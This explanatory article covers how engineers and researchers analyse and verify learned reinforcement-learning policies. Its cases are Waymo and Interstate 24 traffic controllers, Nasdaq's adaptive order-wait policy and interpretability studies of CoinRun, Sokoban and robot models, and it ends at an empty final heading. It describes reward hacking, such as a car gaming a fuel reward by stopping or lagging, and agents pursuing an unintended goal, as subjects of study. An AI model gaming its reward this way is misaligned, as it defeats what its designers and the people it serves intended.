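# Analysing and verifying reinforcement learning policies in driverless cars, financial markets and social robots

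## What a learned policy is and where such policies run

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves at a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts to score higher in future. This training produces a policy, which is a rule that turns what a system observes into an action. The method became famous through programs that beat strong human players at Go and StarCraft. It now also helps to drive taxis, set speed limits on a motorway and trade shares.

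In nearly all of these systems the policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters. Nobody writes down the rule the network follows, and a person who reads the parameters learns next to nothing about what the system will do on a wet road or in a falling market. Analysts therefore study the policy from the outside. They look for the causes of individual actions, prove mathematical bounds on the network's output, search simulators for situations in which it fails, add safeguards while it runs, and study records of its use.

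### A car and a stalled lorry

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a lorry stalled 100 metres ahead. Once a second, a program picks one of three actions: hold the speed, brake gently at 3 metres per second squared, or brake hard at 8. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the speed, the gap, how wet the road is and whether the lorry is about to move off. The *observation* is the part of the state that the program receives through its sensors, here perhaps only the speed and the gap. After each action, the program receives a *reward*, a single number. A designer might set it at −100 for a collision, with small penalties for harsh braking and for every second of delay.

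Physics fixes what is possible. From 20 metres per second, gentle braking needs about 67 metres and hard braking 25. If the car holds its speed for two seconds, 60 metres remain and gentle braking no longer suffices. After four seconds 20 metres remain and no action prevents the crash. The −100 thus arrives some time after the mistake that caused it, which is why a learner that chased only the next reward would never learn to brake. Reinforcement learning maximises a *discounted* sum of all the rewards to come:

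$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. A lower $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. If a collision has a reward of −100, a collision ten steps ahead counts as −35 at the current step with $\gamma = 0.9$, and as −99 with $\gamma = 0.999$.

One family of methods, Q-learning, estimates for each state $s$ and action $a$ the discounted total $Q(s,a)$ that follows from taking $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each step yields a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, and the program corrects its old estimate:

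$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate at each update. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9, that $\alpha$ is 0.1, and that the small penalties are zero. At 20 metres from the lorry even the best action, hard braking, only delays the crash by one step, so its value is −90. If the car holds its speed at 40 metres, it receives no immediate penalty ($r = 0$) but arrives at 20 metres, and the estimate for holding speed at 40 metres drops from 0 to −8.1. A second attempt lowers it to −15.4, and many repetitions bring it close to −81. Hard braking at 40 metres stops the car in time and keeps a value of zero, so the policy, which takes the action with the highest value, comes to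 brake there. Repeated updates thus pass the crash penalty back to the earlier choice that led to the crash.

A table of such values works for a toy problem with three actions. For a car with cameras, engineers replace the table with a neural network that estimates $Q$. Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, directly adjust the parameters of the policy network to make actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less probable. A popular version, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much any one update can change the policy.

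### The closed loop

Unlike a program that labels photographs, a driving policy affects its own later inputs, since how it brakes now determines the gap it will face a second later. The policy and its surroundings affect each other, and engineers call the two together a *closed loop*. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) attribute most of the special difficulty of checking policies to this loop. They point out that a policy can respond correctly to small disturbances at every step and still end in an unsafe state because errors accumulate over a long run.

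Suppose a recorded human driver starts braking 72 metres from the lorry, holds a steady 3 metres per second squared and stops 5 metres short. A policy that always brakes a tenth less than the human did looks excellent when scored against this recording. Its braking is off by only 0.3 metres per second squared at every moment, and each new frame puts the car back where the human had it. When the policy controls the car, there is no such correction and the error accumulates. The car needs 74 metres to stop instead of 67, and it hits the lorry at about 13 km/h.

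A better policy would notice the shrinking gap and brake harder. It might also reach a combination of speed and distance that careful human drivers never produce, so nothing like it appeared in the training data. This mismatch between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use is called *distribution shift*, and a policy can cause it through its own small mistakes. A high score on fixed test data is therefore weak evidence of how a policy will drive.

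Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as a Google project, makes the same point from practice in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, posted in August 2026. The company compares replaying recorded traffic to stepping into a video, where the other cars move but don't react to the policy. Its engineers instead use a closed-loop simulator, in which the simulated traffic does react. This is the right test for a policy, but its results are only as good as the simulated reactions.

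### Three kinds of claim

Statements about what a policy will do come in three kinds, and it is easy to offer evidence for one in support of another.

Some claims about a policy concern a single decision, such as "At 40 metres and 20 metres per second, give or take the sensor error, the policy never holds its speed". Marzari and colleagues call such claims step-wise. Checking one takes only the network and a range of inputs, with no model of the road.

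Others concern behaviour over time, for example that the car never hits the lorry if it starts at 20 metres per second with at least 70 metres to spare. To establish this, an analyst must also know how the car responds to braking and what the lorry might do, and the possibilities multiply with every step, so fewer tools are available. All but three of the methods that Marzari and colleagues tabulate deal with a single step.

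The widest claims are about a group, either several learners that respond to one another or the people a policy affects. Two examples are "If one car in 25 runs this policy, the traffic behind it burns less fuel" and "Trading programs that learn side by side will go on competing".

None of these claims guarantees the others. The car that never holds its speed at 40 metres may still brake too gently and crash, so a claim about one decision can be true while a claim about the journey is false. A car that never hits anything may brake so abruptly that it causes a traffic jam behind it. A policy can also make a questionable choice and then recover, so a safe journey does not show that every decision was sound.

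### Frozen policies and policies that go on learning

Engineers can switch off learning before they deploy a policy. The parameters of such a *frozen* policy no longer change, so the same inputs always produce the same action, or the same probabilities over actions. Any test run since the policy was frozen is therefore a test of the policy now in use. The policy's surroundings may still change, but an analyst can monitor them.

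If a system keeps learning after it is tested, the policy in use is no longer the one that was tested. The analyst then has to study the process that produces policies, including the data it uses, how much one update can change the policy, and the checks made before a new version is used. Outsiders can also influence the policy, because the system learns from what they do around it. When several learning systems share a road or a market, each is part of the others' environment, so testing one alone can miss what they do together.

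A policy with memory can appear to be learning even when its parameters are fixed. Some networks carry forward a summary of earlier steps, so they can respond to identical observations with different actions. When a company advertises a system that "adapts in real time", it may mean this kind of memory or learning, and the two call for different evidence.

### On the road

Waymo runs the largest driverless service whose operator has described using reinforcement learning. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, which Waymo posted in December 2025, describes a Driver that plans the car's path, a Simulator that generates traffic, weather and sensor readings, and a Critic that judges the quality of driving. Waymo builds all three from one large model. It adapts this model into large "teacher" versions, then trains smaller "student" networks to reproduce the teachers' behaviour, a process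 called distillation. The students are small enough to run in a car, where a separate layer checks each planned path.

Waymo improves the Driver through two loops. The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the Driver practises in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving in logs of real journeys, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and engineers test the revised Driver in the Simulator before the company's safety process clears it for release. New versions reach the road only this way, so by Waymo's description each car runs a fixed policy that the company replaces from time to time.

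Waymo's two posts give only an outline. They do not specify the reward function, the learning algorithm, or how much of the Driver's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning and how much from copying recorded driving. An outsider therefore cannot work out which shortcuts the reward might encourage. Waymo presents the Critic as a safeguard against a Driver that would otherwise be "grading its own homework", yet the Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If this model represents some kind of pedestrian badly, the Simulator could leave out such pedestrians and the Critic could overlook them too. Neither post includes a test of how independent the three are.

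Waymo argues that its design leaves more to inspect than its rivals' systems do. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data straight into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Waymo's model also produces explicit objects and road maps as intermediate outputs, which engineers can compare with the car's real surroundings. Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in drawing this contrast.

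University researchers disclose far more about far smaller systems. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a cruise controller that damps stop-and-go waves, the jams that travel backwards through dense traffic without any visible cause. Its observation consists of the car's own speed (now and over the last half second), the speed of the vehicle in front, the gap between them with its permitted limits, and target speeds for the road up to a kilometre ahead, which a separate planner computes from traffic data some minutes old. The action is an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared. The reward is a sum of four penalties:

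- the fuel that the car and the vehicles behind it burn
- the square of the acceleration, for comfort
- any gap outside the permitted range
- long following times

The researchers included the last two because they foresaw *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way its designer did not want. For example, a car can save fuel and avoid jerks by standing still or by dropping much too far back.

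Lichtlé and colleagues trained the policy on four recorded journeys from Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. In simulation, a lead vehicle replayed each recording, followed by one car under the learned policy and then 24 simulated human drivers. Training took about six hours on 90 processors. A fixed rule overrides the policy with full braking whenever the estimated time to collision falls to six seconds, and the estimate deliberately exaggerates the car's own speed. Under that rule, the car would start braking 142 metres from the stalled lorry, more than twice the distance it needs to stop.

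In a one-lane simulator using recordings with many waves, fuel economy rose by over 15 per cent when 4 per cent of the cars used the controller. Fuel economy is measured here in miles per gallon, so this corresponds to about 13 per cent less fuel for the same distance. When the researchers let simulated drivers change lanes and cut into the gaps, the controller still smoothed traffic, but less. In November 2022, researchers also tested learned controllers with the same purpose on a real road, putting them in 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 for a temporary experiment.

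*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned policy that has set the speed limits on 67 overhead gantries along 17 miles of the same road since 8 March 2024, updating them every 30 seconds. All the gantries run copies of one network. Each copy receives the speed and density of traffic at its own gantry and the next one upstream, plus the limit that the next gantry downstream is about to show, and picks a limit between 30 and 70 mph. The reward favours high limits on a clear road and a gradual reduction before a queue.

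The researchers first trained eight simulated gantries on seven miles of road, assuming that only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs, and then tested 34 in simulation. Next they ran the policy in an open loop, using live sensor data but with no effect on traffic, before connecting it to the signs. By the end of April 2024 the system had made about 10 million decisions, and up to 98 per cent of the time its choices took effect without intervention from the fixed safety rules around it. This shows that the policy mostly stays within the rules. Traffic and crash data are needed to show whether it makes the road safer or faster for drivers as a group.

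### In financial markets

The best-documented policy that keeps learning while in use comes from finance. Nasdaq, the American stock exchange, offers an order that is hidden from other traders and trades at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, after a short compulsory wait. The wait protects patient investors from fast traders who can tell that the price is about to move. It has to be long enough to protect them but short enough that the order doesn't miss trades. Until recently it was 10 milliseconds for every stock. A learned policy now sets it separately for each stock, between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds. Every 30 seconds, the policy raises or lowers the wait by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds or leaves it unchanged. When prices are unusually unstable, a fixed rule sets the wait to 12 milliseconds instead.

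The exchange's engineers, Kafkes, Puig Ruiz and colleagues, describe the policy in *Applying Artificial Intelligence & Reinforcement Learning Methods Towards Improving Execution Outcomes* (2022). It is a network with 142 inputs and over 35,000 parameters, trained with a variant of the Q-learning rule above. Its reward combines the fill rate (the share of incoming orders that trade) and the markout (how far the price moves just after a trade), each measured relative to the old 10-millisecond wait. In simulation, the policy raised the fill rate by 20.3 per cent and reduced the markout by 11.4 per cent.

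The simulator is the weak point. Kafkes and colleagues checked it against real trading at a wait of 10 milliseconds, but the policy uses waits of 2.5 milliseconds or less. For those shorter waits, they had to guess from each customer's past habits when traders would cancel their orders. They also present the check as a success because the root-mean-square error was "high", above 0.95. An error should be low, so they presumably mean a correlation.

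Limited results from live use have since become available. *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type* (Basar, 2024) reports that Nasdaq completed the rollout in the second quarter of 2024 and that its chief executive, Adena Friedman, spoke of fill rates up by 20 per cent, very close to the simulated gain. Her remark as reported does not cover markouts, the half of the trade-off that protects the customer.

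Nasdaq retrains the policy every week outside trading hours, keeps the new version only if it performs better, and holds it fixed until the next retraining. American exchanges must run on established, non-discretionary methods, so it became a legal question whether such a system follows rules or exercises judgement. R.T. Leuchtkafer, who commented on the proposal, objected that the same order in the same market could have to wait a different length of time in August than in May. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disagreed in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023), largely because the procedure is settled before each trading day begins. The SEC conceded that the full details of the model are "not readily intelligible", but relied on the published limits to what the policy can do.

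The disclosure is unusually full, with the inputs, the reward, the training method and regular performance statistics all public. Nasdaq must ask the SEC before it changes the inputs or the limits. It can retrain the model, which alters the weight of each input, without asking, but it warns traders if it expects either measure to shift by 10 per cent or more. Nasdaq keeps past versions of the model for the SEC to examine on request, but outside researchers cannot test them.

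Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) sells its clients a system called Aiden, which uses a learned policy to carry out large share orders. Buying a million shares at once would push the price up, so a broker splits the order into small pieces over a set period. According to a technical article by RBC Borealis, the bank's research arm, the policy takes several hundred inputs, including recent price changes, the balance of buying and selling orders and the number of shares still to trade. The action is a degree of urgency, from doing nothing to buying immediately at the asking price. The reward compares the price achieved with the market's volume-weighted average price over the period. RBC trains the policy in a simulated market, sometimes with several learners that compete with one another.

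The platform dates from 2020, according to an RBC announcement in Finextra, and a sponsored article in The Trade offers it to British and European clients. The technical article contains no performance figures. RBC is also unclear on whether the live policy learns. On its product page, RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*, the company says the system learns "from its experiences in the market" and adjusts in real time, but the technical article covers only training in simulation and a network with memory. A frozen policy with memory would fit that article and would also adjust to changing conditions, so a client would have to ask the bank whether last year's test results still apply.

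### Social robots

Social robots deal with people face to face, as tutors, companions or exercise coaches, and their learned policies run mostly in research studies. A tutoring robot might observe a child's answers and gaze, choose between a harder exercise, a hint and a word of praise, and earn reward for correct answers or for attention. The parts are the same as in the car, but a child is much harder to model than a lorry, because the child learns, gets bored, and grows fond of the robot or tired of it. Even if the policy is frozen, the child will have changed after a month, partly because of the robot. The reward is also only a proxy for learning, which is much harder for a robot to measure than attention, and a policy may find ways to hold a child's attention that teach nothing.

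## Explaining why a policy acts as it does

A tutoring robot that teaches a child and one that merely holds the child's attention may act alike for weeks, so a record of a policy's actions may not show what it has learned to do. Analysts therefore look for explanations of what determines those actions. An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies the real cause, which analysts can test by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the action changes as the explanation predicts. Some methods relate the policy's inputs to its outputs without looking inside the network. Others examine the network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes between observation and action.

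### One record, two possible goals

An agent can behave well while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to finish these levels well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

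Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*: in new situations the policy keeps its skills but pursues an unintended goal. This is not reward hacking, since the reward in CoinRun was exactly what the designers wanted and the agents scored poorly in the new levels. During training, going right and going to the coin earned the same rewards, so no amount of training data could show which goal an agent had learned.

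Test scores can mislead too. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, but a script that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent probably collected most of its coins just because they lay in its path.

Even "it goes right" was only a guess at the goal, since the agents might have been heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The *critic*, a part of the agent that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a coin in view made no discernible difference. In place of the coin, the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall.

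Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A later paper on training methods, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), also scores its policies on the substitute goal, which training never rewards. This distinguishes a policy with the wrong goal from an incompetent one. All these tests depend on somebody suspecting that the coin's position mattered. Nobody has a list of every accidental correlation in the training data of a car or a trading system, so the first use of an explanation is to suggest which ones to test.

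### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* is a heat map laid over a policy's input. The bright regions are those where a change to the input most alters the output. One way to make a map is to blur a small patch $i$ of the image $x$, run the network again on the altered image $\tilde{x}_i$, and record the change in the score $f$ of the chosen action:

$$\text{saliency}(i) = \left| f(x) - f(\tilde{x}_i) \right|$$

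Other versions compute the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, or paint over a whole object with the background colour. In the stalled lorry example, an analyst would expect the map to be bright on the lorry when the policy brakes.

By the late 2010s researchers often used saliency maps to support claims about what game-playing agents had learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on these maps. Only three came with any further experiment. Some could not have been tested, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy.

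The three researchers then tested their own claims on two Atari games. They used rebuilt versions in which an experimenter can set the position of every object, so they could change the game situation itself, whereas a saliency method only blurs the image.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Trained agents often open a tunnel at one side of the wall and send the ball through it, and the saliency map highlights the area around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the highlighting should have moved with the bricks when they were shifted sideways. The highlighting weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right, and its pattern also changed when the ball and paddle moved too, so it depended at least partly on where the tunnel was.

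The second game was Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character, as if the agent used the score to find its way around the board. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, ran it backwards, reset it to zero or replaced it with random numbers. These changes worsened the agent's play by different amounts, yet the score's brightness on the map hardly changed. The agent did respond to the score, but the map did not show how. They also tested the impression that enemies grow brighter on the map as they approach, and found that moving enemies nearer or farther had almost no effect on their brightness.

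Results from two games and one type of agent, without memory, don't establish how saliency maps behave in general, but they do show where the inference fails. The map correctly shows that smudging a patch changes the network's output, but the conclusion that "the agent recognises tunnels" is the reader's interpretation. The game could also never produce the smudged image, so the network's response to it may have little to do with normal play. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses, and later researchers have heeded their warning. A 2025 study of planning, described below, avoids such maps because they leave room for subjective interpretation.

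### Shapley values

A saliency map changes one thing at a time and so handles combinations badly. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide a result among several contributors by averaging over every order in which they could have joined. To explain an action, the contributors are the features of the state, and the result is the probability that the policy takes the action. Let $v(C)$ be that probability when only the features in the set $C$ are known, averaged over the situations the policy meets in which those features have their current values. With $n$ features in the full set $F$, feature $i$ receives

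$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

Suppose the car is 40 metres from the lorry at 20 metres per second, and the policy brakes hard with these (invented) probabilities:

| Features known | Probability of hard braking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Speed only | 0.20 |
| Gap only | 0.50 |
| Speed and gap | 0.90 |

The gap adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The speed adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

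*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) extended the use of Shapley values from explaining a policy's choices to explaining its performance. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes three quantities that can be divided among the features: the probability of an action, the reward the agent will go on to collect, and the agent's own prediction of that reward. A feature's share can differ between them. For example, if a car brakes identically on wet and dry roads, the wet surface has no share in the action but may have a large share in the predicted reward, because a wet road makes a crash more likely.

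The averaging can give credit to an input that the network ignores. Suppose the car measures the gap by both radar and camera, that the two always agree, and that the network's weights on the camera reading are all zero. Knowing either reading is then as good as knowing both, so each receives half the credit, even though disconnecting the camera would change nothing. An analyst can avoid this by filling in unknown features at random, but then the network has to process impossible combinations, such as 40 metres on the radar and 90 on the camera. Either way, the analyst still has to test the supposed cause directly.

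The formula is also slow to compute because it sums over every subset of features. The network that sets Nasdaq's waiting time has 142 inputs, which gives more than $10^{42}$ subsets, so in practice analysts have to sample them. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) sketches a way to do this but does not test its accuracy or speed.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

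Another approach is to build a second policy that acts like the first but that people can read. A *decision tree* is a natural choice. It is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the gap under 45 metres?", that ends in an action. A tree can be fitted to a record of the network's decisions, but its own small mistakes then take it to situations that the record does not contain, a problem called distribution shift.

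An older method, DAgger, deals with this by letting the copy play and asking the expert what it would have done. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on it. Their algorithm, VIPER, needs the trained network and its Q-values. It works in rounds:

1. Play a number of games, with the network in control in the first round and the latest tree in control afterwards.
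2. Label every state visited with the action the network would take there, and add these examples to a growing collection.
3. Draw a new training set from the collection, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to that training set with a standard algorithm.
5. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight in step 3 measures how much a wrong action could cost in state $s$:

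$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of acting as the network does, and the second term is the value of the worst available action. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the values are those worked out earlier. At 60 metres from the lorry, the car can hold its speed for another second and still stop in time, so every action has a value of 0 and the weight is 0. At 40 metres, hard braking is worth 0 and holding speed is worth −81, so the weight is 81. At 20 metres a crash is certain, but hard braking is worth −90 and holding speed −100, so the weight falls to 10. VIPER therefore uses more of the tree's limited number of questions on the states where the choice of action matters most.

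Bastani and colleagues give an extreme example of how counting every disagreement with the expert equally can go wrong. In a small artificial problem, a policy that matches the expert in every state but one earns nothing, while another that matches it almost nowhere earns nearly the maximum reward. A method that counts errors would pick the policy that earns nothing.

In the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score. DAgger, which does not use the weights, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Three nodes were enough for a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. For a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, slightly below the network's 4,189.

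*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always trace the rules behind an action in a VIPER tree, but that a person cannot work through a deep tree by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires. *MAVIPER* (2022) extended the algorithm to several agents at once. Other researchers extract short programs instead of trees, but the 2024 paper notes that these methods need either carefully designed building blocks or a large language model to describe the result.

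The Pong tree took seven numbers as input, such as the ball's position and velocity, rather than the raw screen image. Other readable policies for image-based games rely on a neural network to pick out the objects first. In a driverless car, the readable part of such a policy would not show whether the network had recognised a pedestrian.

A tree can behave differently from the network it copies. In a toy version of Pong, a 31-node tree scored perfectly over 50 games. Bastani and colleagues then used an automatic solver to find a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The original network did not fail there, though they could not tell whether it failed elsewhere. They repaired the tree by adding one node and used the solver to prove that the repaired tree never loses. An analyst who reads the tree to learn about the network could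 therefore find faults that the network lacks and miss faults that it has.

The mismatch disappears if the tree is the policy from the start. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, which trains trees directly instead of copying a network. Its case study resembles CoinRun, with a small grid where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The resulting fault was visible in the tree without specially designed test levels, and the repaired policy solved grids with the goal and lava in random places. This is a strong argument for readable policies where they perform well enough, although driving on a road is much more complex than crossing a small grid.

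### Reading a plan inside the network

For large networks, the alternative is to study their internal workings. The most thorough work of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares of a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agents in these studies are *model-free*, meaning that they learned by trial and error alone, without the kind of program a chess engine has for predicting the results of its moves. Their network, called DRC, has memory and passes its data through three layers three times before each move. It plays well, and it solves more puzzles when it has to wait a few steps before its first move. This looks like planning, though a large stock of learned habits might produce the same behaviour.

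Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to read a plan from the agent's activations. They used *linear probes*, classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of activations. Every layer of the network stores 32 numbers for each square of the board. The probes used these numbers to predict which way the agent would next step onto the square and which way it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer. A powerful classifier might solve the puzzle by itself, so the researchers kept the probes tiny (160 weights) and trained control probes on the raw board. The probes on the activations did far better than the controls. Drawn on the board as arrows, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate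 predictions of its later actions.

A probe shows only that information is present in the network, so Bush and colleagues next changed that information. They designed levels with a short and a long route, which the agent normally solves by the short one. On the squares of the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

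| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe vectors | Agent's own route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the control, random vectors sent the agent the long way in about three levels out of ten, so the 56 per cent success rate for boxes in the first layer is less impressive than it looks on its own. The other results leave little doubt that the decoded routes help determine the agent's moves.

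Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a separately trained network of the same design and found that its plan can be read without a probe. The network has 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers covering the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high value on a square means that the agent or a box will move in a particular direction from there. Erasing the stored contents of these channels at every step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels and 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

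Taufeeque and colleagues also changed individual channels to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to make. This worked 86.3 per cent of the time for boxes, against 82.5 per cent with probes, and 53.2 per cent of the time for the agent's own movements, against 20.7 per cent with probes. They attribute the difference to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe gives weight to any activation that helps it predict, even one that has no effect on the action. A low success rate with a probe's vector can therefore mean that the probe is poor, even if the agent has a plan.

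Once the researchers had located the plan, they could examine the weights that build it. The network marks short pieces of route beside the boxes and the targets, then extends them one square at a time from both ends. Walls and other obstacles put negative values on the route, and these values spread back along it and erase the dead end. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

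The researchers tested several predictions of this account. When they removed the connections through which two directions compete, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. They found the same mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

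One finding resembles the CoinRun case. The network does not give long routes a lower value, even though the agent loses 0.1 of reward with every move. The agent prefers short routes because they join box and target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. This is harmless in ordinary puzzles, but no record of ordinary play would have revealed it.

Sokoban suits this kind of analysis unusually well because the whole board is visible and each square has its own place in the network, which makes a plan easy to draw. A driving network has no such clear correspondence between places on the road and the numbers inside it. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another architecture and in a simplified Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

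### Robots that take instructions

Researchers have since applied the same methods to *vision-language-action models*, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Most learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, without a reward. But they still run in a closed loop, and probes and interventions do not depend on how the network learned.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons that correspond to words. Each active neuron in these networks adds a fixed vector to the running computation. The networks were developed from language models, so the researchers could translate each vector into the words it makes more probable. They grouped neurons whose words suggested "fast", "slow", "up" and so on, and held them at a constant value while the robot worked,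 which is called *steering*. In simulation, the "fast" groups produced on average 28 per cent more movement of the robot's hand than the "slow" groups.

On a real arm, the "low" neurons gave the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the slowest movements, but the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference compared with no steering. Randomly chosen neurons also had little effect, which supports the claim that the words matter. The speed test is limited because the arm always carried out the unsteered movement, while the researchers only computed what the steered models would do at each step. The result therefore concerns single decisions. An arm that followed the slower commands might have drifted into situations where they no longer worked.

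It is harder to tell what such a model has learned from its demonstrations. Some models succeed in over 90 per cent of a benchmark's tasks but fail when somebody moves an object a few centimetres. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) asked whether these models move the arm to the object or to the place where the object used to be. They recorded a model's activations during one task and wrote them into the same model while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. With the model π0.5, the arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes. The figure was 52 per cent for SmolVLA and 57 per cent for GR00T N1.5.

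They repeated the swap on a real arm with two tasks. With the swap, the arm performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so in 49 trials without the swap, and did so once in 48 trials with random vectors. When the researchers moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on air or the wrong block.

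Grant and colleagues conclude that the model runs motor programs tied to fixed coordinates, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that its late layers contain a destination in space. The swap replaced activations in the last two of the 18 layers that generate the movement, by which point the network has mostly chosen it, so it is unsurprising that the arm then repeated the recorded movement. Without the swap, the same model reached for the displaced object, so the experiment does not show that the whole policy ignores where things are. Tests that move the objects provide more direct evidence of that fault, and in one that Grant and colleagues cite, π0.5 succeeded at most 38 per cent of the time.

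In their work on instructions, one model given an empty instruction still completed 96 per cent of tasks in a set where the scene makes the goal obvious, but only 12 per cent in a set where it does not. When the researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. Yet a probe could identify the type of instruction from the late layers of every model with over 99 per cent accuracy. An engineer who ran only the probe might have reported that the robot understands what people tell it. In four of the five models, editing the language-and-vision part of the network made the robot pursue a chosen goal with no instruction, which shows that the goal has an effect there.

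Other work from 2026 moves towards control. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fixes the features of interest in advance, so that the researchers can check their readings against known values. According to Grant and colleagues, its method can change how π0.5 grasps and which object it chooses. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a controller that must adjust the steering from moment to moment and also complete the task. This addresses the weakness of a fixed setting, but the controller is itself a learned policy that has to be checked. The latest study, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), swaps activations to locate where π0.5 and a newer GR00T model process altered instructions.

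### Whether explanations help people

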